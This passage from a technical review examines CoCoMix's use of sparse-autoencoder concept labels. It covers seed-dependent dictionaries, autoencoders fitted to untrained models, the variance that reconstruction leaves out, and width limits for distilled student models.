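If decay explains the short columns, their length reflects how often latents become labels more than how useful those latents are to the student. A latent that rarely becomes a label gets a low score from the prediction head, so the student rarely selects it and its column shrinks. This would happen whether or not the concept would have been useful, which would weaken the suggestion that the student filters out a weak teacher's bad concepts.

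The distribution of column lengths could help distinguish the explanations. Randomly initialised columns of 1,024 weights differ in length by only about 2 percent, and decay shrinks them all by the same factor. Unused columns should therefore form a narrow cluster near 0.001, or near 0.0002 in the longer run. If the student learned to suppress each concept separately, the lengths should be more spread out. Counting how often the 1,900 concepts were labels would be another check.

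### Another random seed gives another dictionary

An autoencoder's random starting weights depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each latent in one dictionary with a partner in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

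In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, 42 percent of the latents were shared. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Among nine Pythia autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of one autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some unshared latents still had clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another autoencoder fired on small groups of characters inside longer words.

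Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders agreed less than those trained with an L1 penalty. Agreement also fell with larger dictionaries or more active latents, and rose with longer training. CoCoMix's TopK design should therefore reduce agreement, though its small number of active latents (K_SAE) should help.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence to CoCoMix in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a study of TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. In their main experiment, they trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in seed. They call a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appears in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5 percent.

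| GPT-2 autoencoder | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, 32,768 latents | 36% | 16% |
| Layer 7, 32,768 latents | 44% | 7% |
| Layer 7, 16,384 latents, 32 active | 62% | 5% |
| Layer 7, 16,384 latents, 64 active | 52% | 10% |

In the main setting tested by Gerasimov and colleagues, the average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Their figures are more encouraging than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because they compare only decoder directions. CoCoMix uses layer 6, a dictionary of 32,768 latents and 32 active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues tested settings on either side of these, but not the same combination.

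Training the autoencoder for longer can't solve the problem alone. In the main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

#### What a different dictionary would do to the labels

The autoencoder's training seed affects the labels because some latents found with one seed have no counterpart with another. If the seed changed only the order of the latents, the student would learn the same thing with different index numbers. If each of a token's four labels independently had a 75 percent chance of having a counterpart, all four would have one at only about 32 percent of tokens.

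That figure probably overstates the problem, because the labels are unlikely to be a random sample of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for this difference, but removing the unstable ones still raised GPT-2's loss much less. A latent with little effect on the loss should seldom get a high attribution score, so attribution probably favours stable latents. Activation ranking should favour them too, since more of them have very high activations.

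The unstable latents also tend to represent less abstract properties. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for stable latents, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of descriptions for unstable latents and 32 percent for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Losing some unstable latents would do little harm to a method meant to teach abstract concepts.

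Together, the unstable latents occupy nearly the same part of the teacher's space in every run, but each run divides it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while directions in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. For CoCoMix, this suggests that labels from two seeds would give the student much of the same information, but with different boundaries between concepts.

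Training several students on labels from autoencoders with different seeds would show how much the exact dictionary matters for performance. If the students reached the same perplexity, it would matter little. The interpretation of individual concepts would still depend on the seed, so a researcher who wanted to steer a particular concept might find it in one student and not in another.

#### More reproducible dictionaries

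*Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts each decoder direction to a weighted average of representative data points, with positive weights that sum to one. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from that average. On vision models, the paper reports much better agreement between runs than with ordinary autoencoders, and about equally good reconstruction.

They give ordinary autoencoders a stability score of 0.4 to 0.5, which is the average cosine similarity between matched directions. They explain this as almost half of the concepts changing from one run to the next. But a score of 0.5 could mean that half the directions are identical and the rest unrelated, or that every direction has turned by 60 degrees. The second case would be worse for anyone who wants to find the same concept again.

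Archetypal autoencoders haven't yet worked as well on language. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction with them on text. They had more success pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and tuned a new autoencoder from them for about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The designer has to train several autoencoders instead of one, but needs to do this only once because every student can use the result.

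An L1 penalty also makes latents more stable. An autoencoder trained this way, with about 62 active latents per token, had only 0.3 percent of its latents unstable, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, while a TopK autoencoder with 64 active latents explained 89 percent.

### Autoencoders fitted to untrained models

A clear description of a latent doesn't prove that the teacher learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted autoencoders to an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, and an automatic method still produced descriptions that often predicted correctly where a latent would fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison by Heap and colleagues in which standard interpretability scores were often about the same for trained and untrained models.

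A random transformer still gives different tokens different hidden states, and attention mixes in some information about nearby tokens. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent that fires on one word or a few related spellings, and a description of that pattern will be accurate. The pattern comes from the text and the architecture, not from the transformer's training.

The result is a reason to be cautious about CoCoMix's names for latents, such as "site address related". A name can fit the text where a latent fires even if GPT-2 hasn't learned the concept or doesn't use it to predict anything. Attribution gives better evidence of use because it measures the latent's effect on the prediction, but it doesn't test whether the name is accurate.

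The seed comparison does separate the two models, because the autoencoders for the trained GPT-2 had many stable latents across a wide range of similarity thresholds, while those for the random one had few. A trained teacher's dictionary therefore reflects structure that training produced, but the comparison isn't evidence about what any single latent means. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point about latents that recur between runs.

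If token identity accounted for most of the value of activation labels, labels from a random teacher should work nearly as well as labels from a trained one. That result would count against the idea that the labels transfer concepts, and testing for it on the smallest student would take little compute.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every label is a latent, so information that the dictionary doesn't represent can't appear in the labels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments on layer 7 of GPT-2, an autoencoder with 16,384 latents explained 86 percent of the variance with 32 latents active per token and 89 percent with 64. A larger dictionary would explain somewhat more, but a noticeable part of the hidden state would still be missing.

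Variance is only a rough guide because a small component can strongly affect the prediction, so researchers also replace the hidden state with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.3 to 3.44 with the layer 6 autoencoder from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which has about 50 active latents per token. By comparison, CoCoMix lowered its students' loss on OpenWebText by about 0.025. The two numbers measure different things, but the missing information is clearly not negligible.

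When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent autoencoder into GPT-4, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of the compute used for GPT-4. By a more common measure, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2 percent of the loss. Even a poor autoencoder scores well on that measure, because it compares the reconstruction with setting the whole hidden state to zero, which badly damages the model.

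The autoencoder must discard some useful information, because removing only noise wouldn't make the teacher's predictions worse. Some of what it discards may well be noise, and Tack and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder helps by removing noise from the hidden state. Gao and colleagues also consider unstructured noise a possible reason why reconstruction error levels off.

A feature with no latent can never become a label. The limit of four labels omits far more at any one token, but the latents it omits can become labels at other tokens.

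A designer could estimate the importance of the missing part with the gradient that attribution already computes. Adding the error back to the reconstruction would lower the teacher's loss by approximately

$$-\,\mathbf{e} \cdot \nabla_{\hat{\mathbf{h}}} L$$

This takes one extra dot product per token. If the result were often larger than the fourth label's estimated benefit, the dictionary would be missing information useful enough to label. The designer could then try a larger dictionary or a higher K_SAE, or give less weight to the concept loss at those tokens.

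### Does the student have room for the teacher's features?

Even with perfect labels, a student might be too narrow to represent all the features behind them. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose a minimum width for students trained by ordinary distillation. Let F be the number of features in the teacher and α the average share of tokens at which a feature is inactive. Their theorem says that a student with hidden states of width d can represent at most d × g(α) features, where

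$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Rarer features need less room, because they seldom interfere with one another. The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features and that its width is the main bottleneck. Under these assumptions, the loss can't fall below the sum, over the features that don't fit, of each feature's importance times its average squared activation.

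The smallest width that fits every feature is F / g(α). Since F(1 − α) is the average number of features active at a token, call it K, this simplifies to

$$d^* = K \ln\frac{F}{K}$$

Sarkar and Deka measured these quantities with autoencoders on Pythia-410M, whose hidden states are 1,024 dimensions wide. At layer 12, 28,665 of 32,768 latents were alive and 218 were active on average, which gives a minimum width of 1,065. The minimum widths at layers 8 and 16 were 1,147 and 1,186. By this count, the teacher is slightly too narrow for its own features, so the formula can't be an exact limit.

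The measurements are also inconsistent. For layer 8, the table lists 235 active latents, but the text gives about 7,400, which would raise the minimum width from 1,147 to about 10,600. For the two deeper layers, the text gives the share of dead latents as 15 to 40 percent, but the table implies 11 to 13 percent.

They then distilled the teacher into students with widths from 128 to 1,024. The final distillation loss fell steadily with width, from 1.32 to 0.59, and the theorem fits this pattern closely after they add a constant and a scaling factor. But wider students also have more parameters, from 18 million to 405 million, which could produce the same trend. Sarkar and Deka attribute the remaining 0.59 to the architecture, but the widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. Unfinished training is a simpler explanation, because that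 student trained on only about 490 million tokens.

The theorem doesn't apply to a student that is wider than its teacher. Only the smallest CoCoMix student, with a width of 512, is narrower than GPT-2. For the CoCoMix dictionary, the formula gives a width of 32 × ln(32,768 / 32), or about 222. The smallest student is more than twice as wide as that, so the theorem would predict no loss from its being too narrow.

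That figure depends heavily on the autoencoder's settings. With the same dictionary size and 128 active latents, the minimum width would be about 710, and the smallest student would be too narrow. The result therefore partly reflects the choice of autoencoder settings, since the teacher would be the same in both cases. The theorem also concerns a student that copies the teacher's output, while a CoCoMix student predicts four labels and needs room for its own features.

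One of Sarkar and Deka's experiments is more useful for judging small students. They tested whether simple classifiers could still detect six broad properties, such as whether a text was in French or about sports, from the students' hidden states. In the narrowest student, accuracy for sports fell only from 96.5 to 94.1 percent, and accuracy for the other five changed by less than 3 percentage points. If a narrow CoCoMix student can't represent every concept, it will probably lose the many rare and specific ones before the broad ones.
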